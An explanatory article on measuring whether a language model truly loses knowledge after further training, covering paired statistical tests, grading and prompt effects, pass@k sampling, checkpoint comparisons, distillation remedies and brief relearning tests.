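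In an appendix, they use a stricter count. They take two seeds at a time and keep only the items on which both runs of the old model agree and both runs of the new model agree. Then they divide the number of stable losses by the number of stable items. If both models guess at random on every run, a four-option question has a 19% chance of appearing lost in a single comparison, but only a 3.5% chance of counting as a stable loss. Across the sub-benchmarks, the stricter measure correlated closely with chance-adjusted forgetting, and the overall trends stayed the same. This supports the comparisons between models and subjects, but it is weaker support for the exact percentages, since two measures can correlate closely even if one is always too high.

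One of the pairs that Harmon and colleagues compared gives a rough idea of the noise that remains after the adjustment for chance. Intellect-2, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, hardly improved even on the mathematics it was trained for, and they suspect that its training left it largely unchanged. It still lost 1.3% of the items and gained 1.4% after the adjustment. If it had guessed afresh each time, about 3% would have remained on four-option questions, so it probably repeated some of its guesses. A loss of 1 or 2% in another model of this kind could also be noise.

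Scores also vary by chance between training runs, and repeating the questions doesn't measure this variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes repeating the same fine-tuning with another seed, which changed the order of the data and the starting values of the added weights. The variation between runs was roughly twice the sampling error of a 1,000-item benchmark, which is about 3.4 points. A team needs to train more than once to claim that a training recipe causes forgetting, but not to decide whether to deploy one particular model.

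### Testing whether the fall is real

In 1947 the statistician Quinn McNemar proposed a test for paired results of this kind. It ignores the 800 questions on which the models do equally well or badly and looks only at the 200 that flipped. If the training did no harm on balance, each flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss, so the number of losses should behave like the number of heads in 200 tosses of a fair coin. That would be about 100, give or take 7. The example has 150. With $b$ lost and $c$ gained items, McNemar's statistic is

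$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(150-50)^2}{200} = 50,$$

and anything above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. The chance of so lopsided a result from a fair coin is less than one in a billion. Kübler and colleagues recommend computing that probability exactly and looking only for a decline, which makes the test more sensitive.

Random flips don't bias McNemar's test, because they go in both directions equally often. But they bias it against the new model if a team keeps only the items the old model got right and reuses those same answers as the baseline, because then every flip is a loss.

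The test shows that there was a fall, and a confidence interval shows how large it may be. The standard error of the net fall is

$$\sqrt{\frac{F + BT - (F-BT)^2}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.20 - 0.01}{1000}} \approx 1.4 \text{ points},$$

so the 95% interval is about 10 ± 2.7 points. Someone who knew only the two averages would have to treat them as results from separate exams, and the interval would widen to ± 3.8.

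Asking each question several times and averaging the marks helps even more. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently each time, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging reduces only prediction noise, but that was the larger of the two in most of the benchmarks Wang examined. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the scores of two typical models must differ by 11 points to be significantly different if the analysis ignores the pairing. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

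All these calculations compare losses with gains. Kübler and colleagues show why this comparison matters by compressing the 8-billion-parameter Llama model in different ways. One version flipped 8.7% of the items with no loss of accuracy. Another flipped 9.0%, but its accuracy fell by 0.79 points, a decline the test clearly detected.

McNemar's test compares the number of items lost with the number gained, so a model that loses 150 items and gains 150 others passes it. Anyone concerned about particular pieces of knowledge should therefore also compare the number of lost items with the number that seem lost when the old model is run twice. Repeated runs of both models can show which losses are real. If the old model gets a question right in all eight runs and the new model gets it wrong in all eight, luck is an unlikely explanation. For a question that both models answer correctly half the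 time, the chance of this result is 1 in 65,536.

### Claiming that nothing important was lost

Further training may have harmed a model even when the test finds no significant difference. *BanglishDepYT* (2026) compares two versions of a classifier that looks for signs of depression in Bengali social media comments, one with extra pretraining on similar text. On 150 test comments, the extra pretraining corrected 17 errors and introduced 9. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.17, so the improvement isn't significant. Because the test set is small, the formula above gives a wide range for the net effect, which could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 12.

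To claim that there was no important loss, a team must compare the result with the limit it set before training. Medical researchers call such a limit a non-inferiority margin and use it to test whether a cheaper drug is nearly as good as the standard one. Suppose the team will accept a net fall of up to 2 points. It can make the claim only if the whole confidence interval for the fall lies below 2 points. In the main example the interval runs from 7.3 to 12.7, so the new model fails. If the model had lost 30 items and gained 25, the interval would run from a gain of about 1 point to a fall of just under 2, and the model would narrowly pass.

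Requiring a minimum difference can also guard against reading too much into small differences. *Maya a1* (2026) requires both a probability below 0.01 and a difference of at least 5 points, and sets both limits before the results of its main comparison.

How many questions a team needs depends on the share of items that flip. From the formula that Kübler and colleagues give for the power of their test, the number required for an 80% chance of detecting a net fall is approximately

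$$N \approx \frac{6.2\,p}{\delta^2},$$

where $p$ is the share of items that flip and $\delta$ the size of the fall. If 10% of the items flip, it takes about 690 questions to detect a fall of 3 points and about 6,200 to detect a fall of 1 point.

To save money, Kübler and colleagues suggest leaving out questions that are unlikely to flip. They asked the unchanged model every MMLU-Pro question ten times and dropped the 5,604 that it got right every time or wrong every time, almost half of the set. The remaining questions still included 2,116 of the 2,472 that flipped under heavy compression. This is sensible for compression, which alters a model only slightly. After further training, however, it would be a mistake to drop the questions that the old model got right all ten times, because losses on those are the most convincing.

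A team that finds no losses can still estimate an upper limit for the true rate of loss. If the new model loses a share $r$ of the items, the chance of seeing no loss in $n$ of them is $(1-r)^n$, which falls to 5% when $r$ is about $3/n$. So if the old model knew 800 answers and the new one gets all of them right, the team can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/800, or roughly 0.4%. With only 20 questions, the limit would be about 15%. To be equally confident that the new model has lost fewer than 1% of the drug interactions that matter, a hospital would need to test a fair sample of 300 and find no losses. One lost item raises the limit to about $4.7/n$, and random flips make a result with no losses hard to get.

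### Looking at a hundred benchmarks at once

Teams usually want to know on which subjects the model got worse, so they divide their questions into sub-benchmarks. With 100 sub-benchmarks and a 5% significance threshold, about five will show a significant decline even if the model lost nothing, and the chance of at least one false alarm is over 99%. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05%. This is hard to reach on a small sub-benchmark, because it takes at least 11 flipped items even if all of them are losses.

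Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to combine benchmarks into one decision. The first pools all the items and works best when the damage is spread widely. The second finds the benchmark with the most surprising decline and uses simulated coin tosses to estimate how often luck alone would produce a decline at least that surprising among so many benchmarks. It works best when only one benchmark suffers. The third combines the benchmarks' separate probabilities using R. A. Fisher's standard method, and falls between the other two. They flag a model if any of the three gives a significant result, which can produce up to three times as many false alarms.

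Pooling items across subjects can hide losses after further training, because large gains in one subject can cancel losses in another. Harmon and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning (training to follow users' requests). The model lost 10.8% of all items and gained 11.4%, so a pooled test for decline would have found none. But in the category they call Culture, it lost 25.3% of items and gained 3.9%.

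### Which kinds of training lose the most

Harmon and colleagues tested their pairs of models on public benchmarks with nearly 100 subdivisions. They call forgetting low below 10%, moderate from 10 to 20%, and high above 20%. These percentages are shares of all the questions, whereas CapTrack's bands measure drops relative to the old score. In the table below, a base model has had only pretraining, and reasoning training teaches a model to work through a problem before it answers.

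| Further training | Models | Lost items, adjusted | Gained items, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder, four sizes | 6.4–8.0% | 4.2–6.2% |
| Continued pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9% | 6.3% |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Coder, Llama 3.1 | 6.7–13.0% | 7.4–11.4% |
| Reasoning training of a base model | QwQ and three DeepSeek-R1 distillations | 5.4–9.3% | 10.0–15.4% |
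| Reasoning training of a base model | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct 7B | 21.4% | 6.7% |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | s1.1 and LIMO | 2.6–7.7% | 5.8–9.1% |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | Seven models, including OpenThinker and OpenMath2 | 1.3–28.8% | 1.4–9.7% |

Most of these totals fall in the paper's low band, and Harmon and colleagues conclude that common training methods cause far less forgetting than earlier research on continual learning suggests. They say in their abstract that continued pretraining on a single field causes moderate forgetting, but in their tables all four code models are in the low band and only the mathematics model is in the moderate one.

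The effect of size is also less regular than the text implies. After instruction tuning, larger models did forget less, with the loss falling from 13.0% for the smallest Qwen2.5-Coder to 8.4% for the largest. But after continued pretraining on code, the loss rose from 6.8% at 3 billion parameters to 8.0% at 14 billion, and only the 32-billion-parameter model lost less than the smallest. The paper states in one passage that gains from instruction tuning increase with size and in another that they decrease. In the tables, they rise at first and then fall.

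The largest gains were in mathematics, where QwQ gained 54.8% of the items without answer options. The largest losses were often in the categories Culture and Knowledge, but these cover less than their names suggest. Knowledge includes an object-counting task and a reading comprehension test. Culture consists of two tasks, one about sports and one about recommending films, so a high loss there doesn't show that a model has forgotten the customs of other countries.

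The breadth of the training data seems to matter more than the training method. OpenMath2, trained on mathematics, lost 28.8% of the items, and two models trained to reason about code lost 14.9% and 17.7%. The three OpenThinker models, whose data covered more fields, lost between 2.9% and 12.6%. Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But they compared finished models from different developers, and those models also differ in size, starting point and amount of data. They ask for better-controlled studies.

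A change of prompt also complicates the comparisons that start from a base model. Harmon and colleagues gave the base models worked examples to show them the format, but gave the later models no examples and told them to reason step by step. On MMLU, one of the largest benchmarks, the base models had to answer without reasoning. Part of the gain in mathematics may therefore come from the change of prompt. Harmon and colleagues attribute much of the gain to better use of what the base model already knew. Comparisons between two instruction-tuned models avoid this problem because both get the same kind of prompt.

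Measured losses also depend on the prompt. Forgetting seemed severe when Harmon and colleagues questioned the models with continued pretraining as a chat user would, without examples, but much of it disappeared when the prompt included worked examples. Some of the models trained to reason about code answered with a number when the prompt asked for the letter of an option. To limit such errors, the researchers used another language model to extract the answers, which made the worst outliers less extreme but did not change the trends. They warn that even their adjusted figure may reflect a failure to elicit knowledge, and "need not imply that the model has lost/unlearned the underlying information".

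## Changing the prompt and the form of the answer

Once a team has a list of lost items, it can sort many of them without changing the model's weights. The test that takes the least work is rereading the saved answers, and the one that takes the most is sampling dozens of new answers to every question. All of these tests recover some items, but that can happen because the grader was too strict, the prompt gave the answer away or the model guessed well.

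### Grading the same answers by meaning

Many trivia benchmarks use exact match, which accepts an answer only if it equals one of the listed answers. "Canberra" passes and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" fails. Some add a score called F1, which gives partial credit for shared words, but it hardly helps a talkative model. If "Canberra" appears in a sentence of twenty words, one word in twenty is right (a precision of 0.05) and nothing is missing (a recall of 1), so

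$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.05 \times 1}{0.05 + 1} \approx 0.095.$$

A better grader is a person or another language model that checks whether the answer means the same as the reference. If an item passes this second grading, the model answered the original prompt correctly, so it still has the fact and can still retrieve it. No other test in this section supports such a firm conclusion, provided the grader is reliable.

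But a lenient grader can hide real losses. For example, a program that searches for "Canberra" would accept "Sydney, Melbourne or Canberra". In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) studied training meant to make models forget chosen examples, and found that a lenient grader and token-level F1 each hid most of the evidence that the models had memorised those examples in the first place. The team should regrade both models' answers without telling the grader which model wrote them. This should include the old model's answers that were first marked wrong, since the strict grader may have rejected good answers from that model too.

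### Three hundred lost trivia answers

Chen and colleagues found a fall in open trivia scores after medical training that shows how much of a loss can come from the form of the answers. They trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions, and every training answer gave the correct option followed by an explanation. Accuracy on these questions rose from 58.1% to 59.4%, and MMLU scores also rose slightly. On TriviaQA, the open trivia test, exact match fell from 65.03% to 43.95%. F1 fell less, from 71.0 to 56.6.

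MMLU and TriviaQA cover different facts, so the model might have kept one set and lost the other. To rule this out, Chen and colleagues tested the model on the same subset of TriviaQA facts with both open-ended and multiple-choice questions. Exact match on the open-ended questions fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, while multiple-choice accuracy barely changed.

They then took 300 questions that the old model had answered correctly and the new one had not, and sorted the new answers by what was wrong with them. The problem was the format or length in 232 answers (77.3%). The other 68 were answers that named the wrong thing, refusals, or acceptable answers that exact match had rejected. A second language model agreed with 97.3% of the labels.

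This finding is mainly about grading. If the 300 are typical and the long answers contained the right name, only about 5 of the 21 lost points would remain under a grader that judged meaning. The second condition is uncertain, because acceptable answers that exact match rejected had a separate category. In one of the published examples, the model begins with the correct word and then continues with an explanation, as its medical training had taught it to do.

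When Chen and colleagues put four worked examples in the prompt, the model answered 270 of the 300 questions correctly (90.0%). The examples show the model how long an answer should be, so most of this recovery probably comes from fixing the format problem found in 232 of the original answers (77.3%). But the model must also have answered at least 38 of the other 68 questions correctly. Some of its original answers to those questions may already have been acceptable. Where the model named the wrong person or place without the examples and the right one with them, it had the fact but had failed to use it. Teams should report the recovery rate for wrong names separately to show how common this is.

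### Old formats and worked examples

A base model is prompted with running text, such as "Question: What is the capital of Australia? Answer:", while a model trained for conversation is prompted through a template that marks where the user's turn ends and its own begins. If the new model fails a question, testers can run the test once more in the format in which the old model succeeded. If it then answers correctly, it can still reach the answer in that format. This doesn't help customers who will only use the new format.

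The old format can also put the new model at a disadvantage. In *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?*, a 2024 study of instruction tuning, Zhang, Cao and colleagues found that Llama 2 became steadily worse at predicting ordinary web text as tuning went on. A plain-text prompt may therefore suit the tuned model as poorly as a chat template suits the base model. The safest comparison is to test both models in both formats.

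Worked examples make the prompt longer, but they show the model what kind of task it faces and what an answer looks like. They carry little risk of teaching the model a fact being tested, because four questions about rivers and composers don't contain the capital of Australia. The risk is greater for skills. If the lost skill is converting dates into an unusual format, four examples may be enough for the model to work out the rule, even if it has forgotten everything about the format.

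### Controls for a new prompt

The old model needs to be tested with every new prompt too, because a better prompt also helps models that have lost nothing. Ying and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without further training, on TriviaQA questions accompanied by a few related facts. Prompting the model to first recite what it knew and then answer raised its accuracy from 51.6% to 57.4%.

The second control is a set of facts that the old model never knew. A team can collect questions that the old model missed in fifty attempts under several prompts and check that the further training didn't teach the answers. Suppose a new prompt brings back 60% of the lost items, but also produces right answers to 8% of the never-known ones. If luck and hints help equally often in both sets, the share that the prompt really recovered is about

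$$\frac{0.60 - 0.08}{1 - 0.08} \approx 57\%.$$

If the prompt gets the model to answer 50% of the never-known facts correctly, it is supplying the answers or making them easy to guess, and the result on the lost items is weak evidence that the model still knows them.

Ying and colleagues retrieve facts related to the question and, to prevent the most obvious leak, delete every fact that contains the answer before the model sees them. The model can still work out the answer from the remaining facts, so the never-known facts are still needed.

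### Pseudo forgetting and the danger of a strong hint

Two groups used the term "pseudo forgetting" in 2024 for losses that leave the ability in place. Zhang and colleagues briefly trained tuned models on ordinary web text and found that this could reverse losses from early in the tuning but only partly reverse later ones. In *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024) changed the prompt instead of the weights.

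In Sun and colleagues' study, models that had learned a series of tasks sometimes responded to earlier tasks as if they were the last one. For example, when asked whether one sentence followed from another, a model answered "Health and Wellness", a topic label from a later task. The researchers began the models' answers with the opening part of a correct line of reasoning. The three larger models (two with 7 billion parameters and one with 13 billion) partly recovered when given the first 20% of the reasoning. But Llama2-13B needed 40% to return consistently to its old level on two of the tasks, and Qwen2-0.5B needed 80%. The researchers checked for leakage and found that giving more than 20% could reveal information about the answer.

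Sun and colleagues therefore tried a hint with no meaning. For each of 100 lost items per task, a search program added a suffix to the question and kept replacing its tokens to make a chosen output more likely. With these suffixes, the models answered over 90% of the items correctly, and Mistral-7B recovered all of its items on one task. They call this direct evidence that the abilities had survived.

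The evidence is weaker than the 90% figure makes it look. The string is meaningless to a reader, but the program chose it, item by item, because it steered the model towards the desired output. In one version that output was the correct answer, and when a task has only two or three possible labels, the search may be able to force any of them. The versions that aimed at the first fifth of a correct line of reasoning are more convincing because the model had to write the rest, though the opening may already point towards one label. A fair control would run the same search towards wrong answers. If it produced those just as easily, the 90% would be evidence of how strong the search is, not of what the model remembers.

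### Why recognition is weaker evidence than recall

Letting the model choose "Canberra" from a list removes the problem of format, but it also lets the model succeed with much less knowledge. The chance correction from the item-by-item comparison accounts for blind guessing on average, though not on any single item. The model can also improve its guesses by ruling out options. If the other options are Paris, Tokyo and Cairo, a model that knows only that those cities are not in Australia will pick Canberra. Using Sydney, Melbourne and Perth instead tests whether it knows the capital.

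The order of the options also affects the score. A model that tends to answer "B" when unsure will get questions right without knowing the answer when the correct option is B. To correct for this, evaluators can ask each question four times, with the right answer in a different position each time, and give credit only if the model is right all four times. A model that always answers "B" then gets no credit, and one that guesses at random each time gets credit for one question in 256 on average.

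Keeping the answer options in a fixed order can also hide knowledge. Khan and colleagues trained models to forget questions from a science benchmark, then reordered the options. The models answered 25% of those questions correctly, compared with 6% for a reference model that had never trained on them. Random guessing would score above 6% on an ordinary multiple-choice test, so the difference between the models is more informative than either score alone. The reference model serves the same purpose as a set of facts the model never knew. The models handled both images and text and were deliberately trained to forget, so the size of the effect may not carry over to accidental losses.

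The simplest form of recognition is a yes-or-no question, such as "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" A model that agrees with everything would pass a test made only of true statements, so each true statement needs a false partner. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tested GPT 5.4 with true and false scores of basketball games played around 2013. The model gave the right score half of the time when asked for it, accepted 80% of the true scores and rejected 88% of the false ones. If the two judgements are independent, it accepts the true score and rejects the false one in about 70% of pairs, and accepts both in about 10%.

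Davidson and colleagues use the term "generation-verification gap" for the difference between a model's ability to produce an answer and its ability to check one. To see how training changes this gap, they trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 150 invented facts. One was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari. They then continued training on unrelated real facts. The models' ability to produce the invented answers collapsed, while their ability to tell true statements from false ones declined more slowly and levelled off higher. Larger models and models trained on the invented facts for longer kept more of their ability to tell true from false.

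Recognition without recall shows that some link between question and answer remains in the weights, but the link may be too weak to produce the answer under any prompt. It doesn't show that the facts were still stored and only access had suffered. The same gap appeared while the models were first learning the facts, when they could already check answers that they couldn't yet produce, so a half-learned fact and a half-erased one may look alike on this test.

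A model can also keep recognizing an answer that is out of date. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on a new answer to an old question, the models began producing the new answer but still accepted both. If a company teaches its model the name of a new finance director, the model may still accept the previous director's name even though the update worked, so its acceptance of the new name doesn't show that it has dropped the old one.

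A model can also get worse at recognizing correct answers after further training. Chen and colleagues' medical training lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 64.8 to 49.0 on TruthfulQA, a test that supplies candidate answers and contrasts true ones with common misconceptions.

### The rank and probability of the right answer

A team that can read the model's token scores can test for the answer without listing candidates. It gives the model the question and records the probability of the right answer's first token and how many tokens score higher. It then adds that correct token to the text, even if the model would have written something else, and repeats the measurement for the next one. Researchers call this teacher forcing. If "Canberra" has fallen from first place to second, behind "Sydney", a small change in the scores has displaced the right answer. A fall to 5,000th place suggests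 a much larger change.

A high rank can be weaker evidence of knowledge than it looks. Llama 3.1 chooses among some 128,000 tokens, so a token in 50th place is in the top 0.04%, but a model that knew only that the answer was a city might put fifty cities at the top. The team can check whether the model, when asked about Australia, ranks "Canberra" above the answers to similar questions, such as "Wellington" and "Ottawa". It should also measure the ranks of answers the model never knew, for comparison. Long names are harder to test, because "New" may score highly just for beginning many names, and once the model has been given "New Del", it can complete "New Delhi" without knowing any geography.

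In Chen and colleagues' study, the first token of the right answer stayed near the top of the model's ranking, and it came first almost as often after the medical training as before. They take this as a sign that the facts were present but inaccessible, but it is at least as good a sign that many answers still began correctly and went wrong afterwards. A model that always picks the likeliest token will start with the right one if it ranks first, so a nearly unchanged first-place rate can't explain a fall of 19 points. Again, much of the loss probably came from the end of the answer, where the model should have stopped.

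### Is task alignment only a few tokens deep?

In *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (December 2025), Wang proposed that task alignment reaches only about three to five tokens into a model's output. On this account, if further training disturbs those tokens, the rest of the answer goes wrong even though the knowledge is intact. This would explain why some losses appear quickly and disappear after a little retraining. It also suggests an easy experiment, which is to give the model the first few correct tokens and see whether it finishes the answer.

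The design of Wang's study can't establish the claim. Its four Qwen models learned to label customers' requests by intent and newsgroup posts by topic. These labels are usually only a few tokens long, which leaves little room to tell shallow alignment from deep. Wang measures depth by counting how many tokens in a row, from the start, reach 0.7 on an alignment score. The score is the cosine, which measures similarity in direction, between the model's token scores and the correct output. Adding the same number to every token score would change the cosine without changing any probability, so the measured depth can change when the model's behaviour does not.

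The paper's main result is that a detector distinguishes spurious from true forgetting with 86 to 91% accuracy. But Wang labeled the runs according to how they were trained. In the "spurious" runs, Wang froze the bottom 30% of the layers, and in the "true" runs, the model made ten passes over new data with very little old data. The detector may only have distinguished these two training recipes. Zheng and colleagues recommend freezing the lower layers to remedy spurious forgetting, but Wang uses it both to cause the problem and as a baseline treatment for it.

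Wang reports that "spurious" losses took 9 to 13 seconds to repair and "true" ones took 115 to 168. The proposed method retrains only the output layer for spurious losses and replays a fifth of the old data for true ones, so the choice of repair may explain part of the difference. The paper also says that fine-tuning ran through Ollama, a program for running models, not training them, so it is unclear how the fine-tuning was done. The idea may still be right for some losses, but it fits the rambling trivia answers poorly because they often started well.

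### Sampling many attempts

Drawing many answers to each question is the most expensive of these tests, and it suits skills such as solving mathematics problems or writing code, where a program can check each attempt. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. To estimate it, the team draws $n$ attempts, counts the $c$ correct ones and calculates

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

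where the fraction is the share of all possible selections of $k$ attempts that contain no correct one. Suppose 2 of 10 attempts are right and $k$ is 5. There are 252 ways to choose five attempts, and 56 of them include neither correct one, so pass@5 is $1 - 56/252$, or about 78%. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into $1 - 0.8^5$ would give 67%, and that shortcut is too low on average.

A high pass@k shows that the model can still produce a solution, but it may hide a severe decline in how often it does. If the old model solved a problem in 40% of attempts and the new one solves it in 4%, pass@1 has fallen tenfold, while pass@64 has only fallen from almost 100% to 93%. Tests should report both figures, because a user who asks once has only a 4% chance of getting a correct solution.

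Guessing limits how large $k$ can usefully be. On a question with four options, sixteen independent guesses include the right one 99% of the time. Facts with few plausible answers have the same problem. Tests of a skill that require a long number or a working program are harder to pass by luck, though a model can still reach the right number through faulty reasoning.

The sampling temperature also affects the result. Zhang and colleagues found that the spread of the model's probabilities kept narrowing as instruction tuning continued. This makes repeated attempts more alike, so pass@64 can fall at a given temperature even if the first attempt has improved. A team can test both models at several temperatures. If all 64 attempts fail, the success rate may still be as high as about 3/64, or roughly 5%, by the rule from the item-by-item comparison.

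### Problems solved only in the middle of training

Comparing a model before and after further training misses anything it learned and then lost during that training. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, looked for such cases by testing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They trained three Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 mathematics problems, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and saved eight checkpoints per run. Many problems went back and forth between solved and unsolved. Li and colleagues use the term "temporal forgetting" for cases where a checkpoint solves a problem that the final model doesn't.

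It affected between 6.4% and 56.1% of the questions, depending on the model and benchmark. (The abstract describes these as shares of the final model's errors, but the paper's own definition and table make them shares of all questions.) The highest figures come from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options. A model that guessed afresh at each of eight checkpoints would be right at least once in the first seven and wrong at the end with probability

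$$(1 - 0.75^7) \times 0.75 \approx 65\%.$$

The range on GPQA was 39 to 56%, so guessing could account for much of it. The range on OlympiadBench, whose competition problems are harder to guess, was 15 to 19%. Even there, the score compares the best of several checkpoints with a single attempt by the last, and a model will solve a problem near the edge of its ability on some attempts and not on others.

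Li and colleagues' sampling experiment removes this advantage. They compared 64 answers per problem from the final version of a 7-billion-parameter model with eight answers from each of the eight checkpoints, so the total number of attempts was the same. Using the mixture of checkpoints raised pass@64 by more than 19 percentage points on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, by 13 on AMC and by 4 on AIME 2025. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 19 points are about six problems.

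The gain is possible because different checkpoints are good at different problems. Suppose the final model solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts and an earlier checkpoint solved it in 10%. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 6% with 64 attempts by the final model and 57% with eight by the earlier checkpoint. The final model hasn't necessarily lost the method, but the method is unlikely to appear in a reasonable number of samples. Using the mixture in practice also requires picking out the right answer among the 64. When Li and colleagues took the most frequent answer, accuracy on AIME 2024 was over 21% with the mixture and 13% with the final model alone.

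A team checking its own model can therefore use saved checkpoints as additional old models. If the model answered an item correctly at the start, still did so in repeated attempts halfway through, and got it wrong at the end, the team knows roughly when the model stopped answering it correctly and can return to the last checkpoint that did.

### A remedy that uses the old model as teacher

If the old model is still available, it can also help prevent losses. Chen and colleagues propose Recall-Anchored Distillation, or RAD. Distillation means training one model to imitate another's probabilities. In RAD, the model imitates its old version during medical training. This training changes only a small set of added weights, so switching them off restores the old model without a second copy in memory.

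RAD alternates between medical questions and 10,000 passages of Wikipedia-style text, from which the researchers removed those containing TriviaQA or PopQA questions or answers. (PopQA is another set of trivia questions.) On the medical questions the model learns as usual. On the general passages, it has to keep its probabilities for the next token close to the old model's. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

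$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{medical}} + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \min\big(D_{\text{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, q_t),\, \tau\big),$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens compared, $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the new and old models' probabilities at token $t$, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new ones depart from the old. The weight $\alpha$ is 1.5. The cap $\tau$, set at 5, stops a few extreme tokens from dominating.

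The comparison method, replay, trains on the same passages with the actual next token as the only correct answer. The table gives exact-match scores for TriviaQA before the slash and PopQA after it.

| Model | Before medical training | Ordinary fine-tuning | With replay | With RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.0 / 19.3 | 44.0 / 11.6 | 32.9 / 3.4 | 51.6 / 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 33.0 / 5.5 | 23.3 / 5.0 | 16.1 / 1.8 | 23.7 / 6.8 |
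| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 30.6 / 3.0 | 1.0 / 1.5 | 3.4 / 1.0 | 9.0 / 2.7 |

RAD beat replay in every case, and medical accuracy was close to or slightly above that of ordinary fine-tuning. On Llama, RAD prevented a little over a third of the drop on TriviaQA. On the larger Qwen model, it prevented almost none of that drop, but it recovered most of the drop on TruthfulQA, raising the score from 49.0 to 58.1.

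Replay did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in five of the six comparisons. Chen and colleagues conclude that the old model's full set of probabilities protects its behaviour and that more general text alone does not. Replay also trains the model to continue encyclopedia prose, which may have been a particular disadvantage on these tests because exact match counts a correct answer as wrong if more text follows it. We can't distinguish the two explanations using these scores, since regrading the answers by meaning could change replay's scores as much as the others.

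A team that controls its own prompts may not need RAD for this problem, because putting four examples in the prompt recovered 90% of the sampled losses on Llama. RAD makes more sense when customers write the prompts. Its success can't show that an ordinarily fine-tuned model still holds the missing facts, because RAD acts during the medical training and may prevent facts from being erased as well as prevent bad habits.

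## Retraining briefly to see whether lost answers return

Some lost items stay wrong under every prompt. A team that has the weights can then briefly train a copy of the new model on similar material and ask those questions again. The training material in this relearning test must not contain the lost answers, because a model that trains on "Canberra" and then writes "Canberra" may have learned it again.

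Birthdays make the clearest case because one person's birthday can't be worked out from other people's. Suppose a model knew the birthdays of 1,000 people before further training and now gets them all wrong. The team retrains it on 800 of the birthdays and asks about the other 200. If the model now gets 150 of the 200 right, those dates must still have been in its weights, and the retraining must only have restored its ability to use them.

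Practicing some forgotten facts can bring back others. Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut described this effect in 1987 in a small neural network that had learned a set of associations and then partly lost them through later learning. Retraining it on a few of the old associations also improved its recall of the rest. This can happen when the later learning has disturbed something that all the associations share, as in the common shift that Palit and colleagues found in language models. Correcting the disturbance for a few facts then corrects it for many.

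### Running the test

A convenient design is to divide the lost items into five groups, retrain on four and test on the fifth. The team repeats this with a fresh copy of the new model each time until every group has been the test group once. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used groups of 157 questions, training on 628 at a time, but ran only two of the five rotations. If there are too few lost items to divide, the team can train on facts of the same kind that the model still gets right.

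Searching the training examples for the lost answers isn't enough, because the model may be able to infer them from other facts. If one example contains a woman's employer and another contains the company's location, the model can work out the city where she works. Deeb and Roger filtered WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, because several of its questions relied on the same information. They also grouped the subjects in MMLU so that the groups had little in common. The gene identifiers that Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi tested would suit this test well because they are nearly as arbitrary as birthdays.

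The examples should resemble in form the questions the model can no longer answer. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) studies how harmless training material can restore knowledge that developers tried to remove, and attributes this to syntax, the way sentences are built. Training on unrelated data can also work. Doshi and Stickland (2024) restored almost all of a model's earlier performance this way in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* A team that gets no recovery from one set of examples should therefore try another before drawing conclusions.

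The learning rate determines how far each training step moves the weights. If it is too low, the lost answers won't return, and if it is too high, the retraining may overwrite the facts the team is looking for. Deeb and Roger tried six rates, each double the last, from 0.0000001 to 0.0000032. Trying a range is worth copying, though these rates suit their model and optimiser and won't necessarily suit others.

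How long to train depends on what the model has lost. The team can train for many steps when the lost facts are arbitrary, such as birthdays, because the model can't learn one person's birthday from examples about other people, however often it sees them. Deeb and Roger made six passes over the examples, tested the model after each and kept the best result. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses 100 passes on two sets of hazardous questions and 30 on a smaller set about the years of historical events.

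Reporting only the best of many results makes the score too high. A model that guessed at random on 157 four-option questions would average 25%, but its best score in 100 tests would typically be about 34%. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* reduces this problem by averaging over several neighbouring passes before taking the maximum. Choosing the learning rate and the stopping point on one group of lost items and reporting the score on another would be safer still.

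The controls for a new prompt apply here too. The team should give the old model the same retraining, because its score afterwards is about the best they can hope for from the new model. They should also ask both retrained models about facts that the old model never knew. These facts should be about as hard to guess as the lost ones, because some unknown facts are much easier to guess than others. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, found that a model that had never trained on certain invented facts gave widely varying probabilities to the missing answers.

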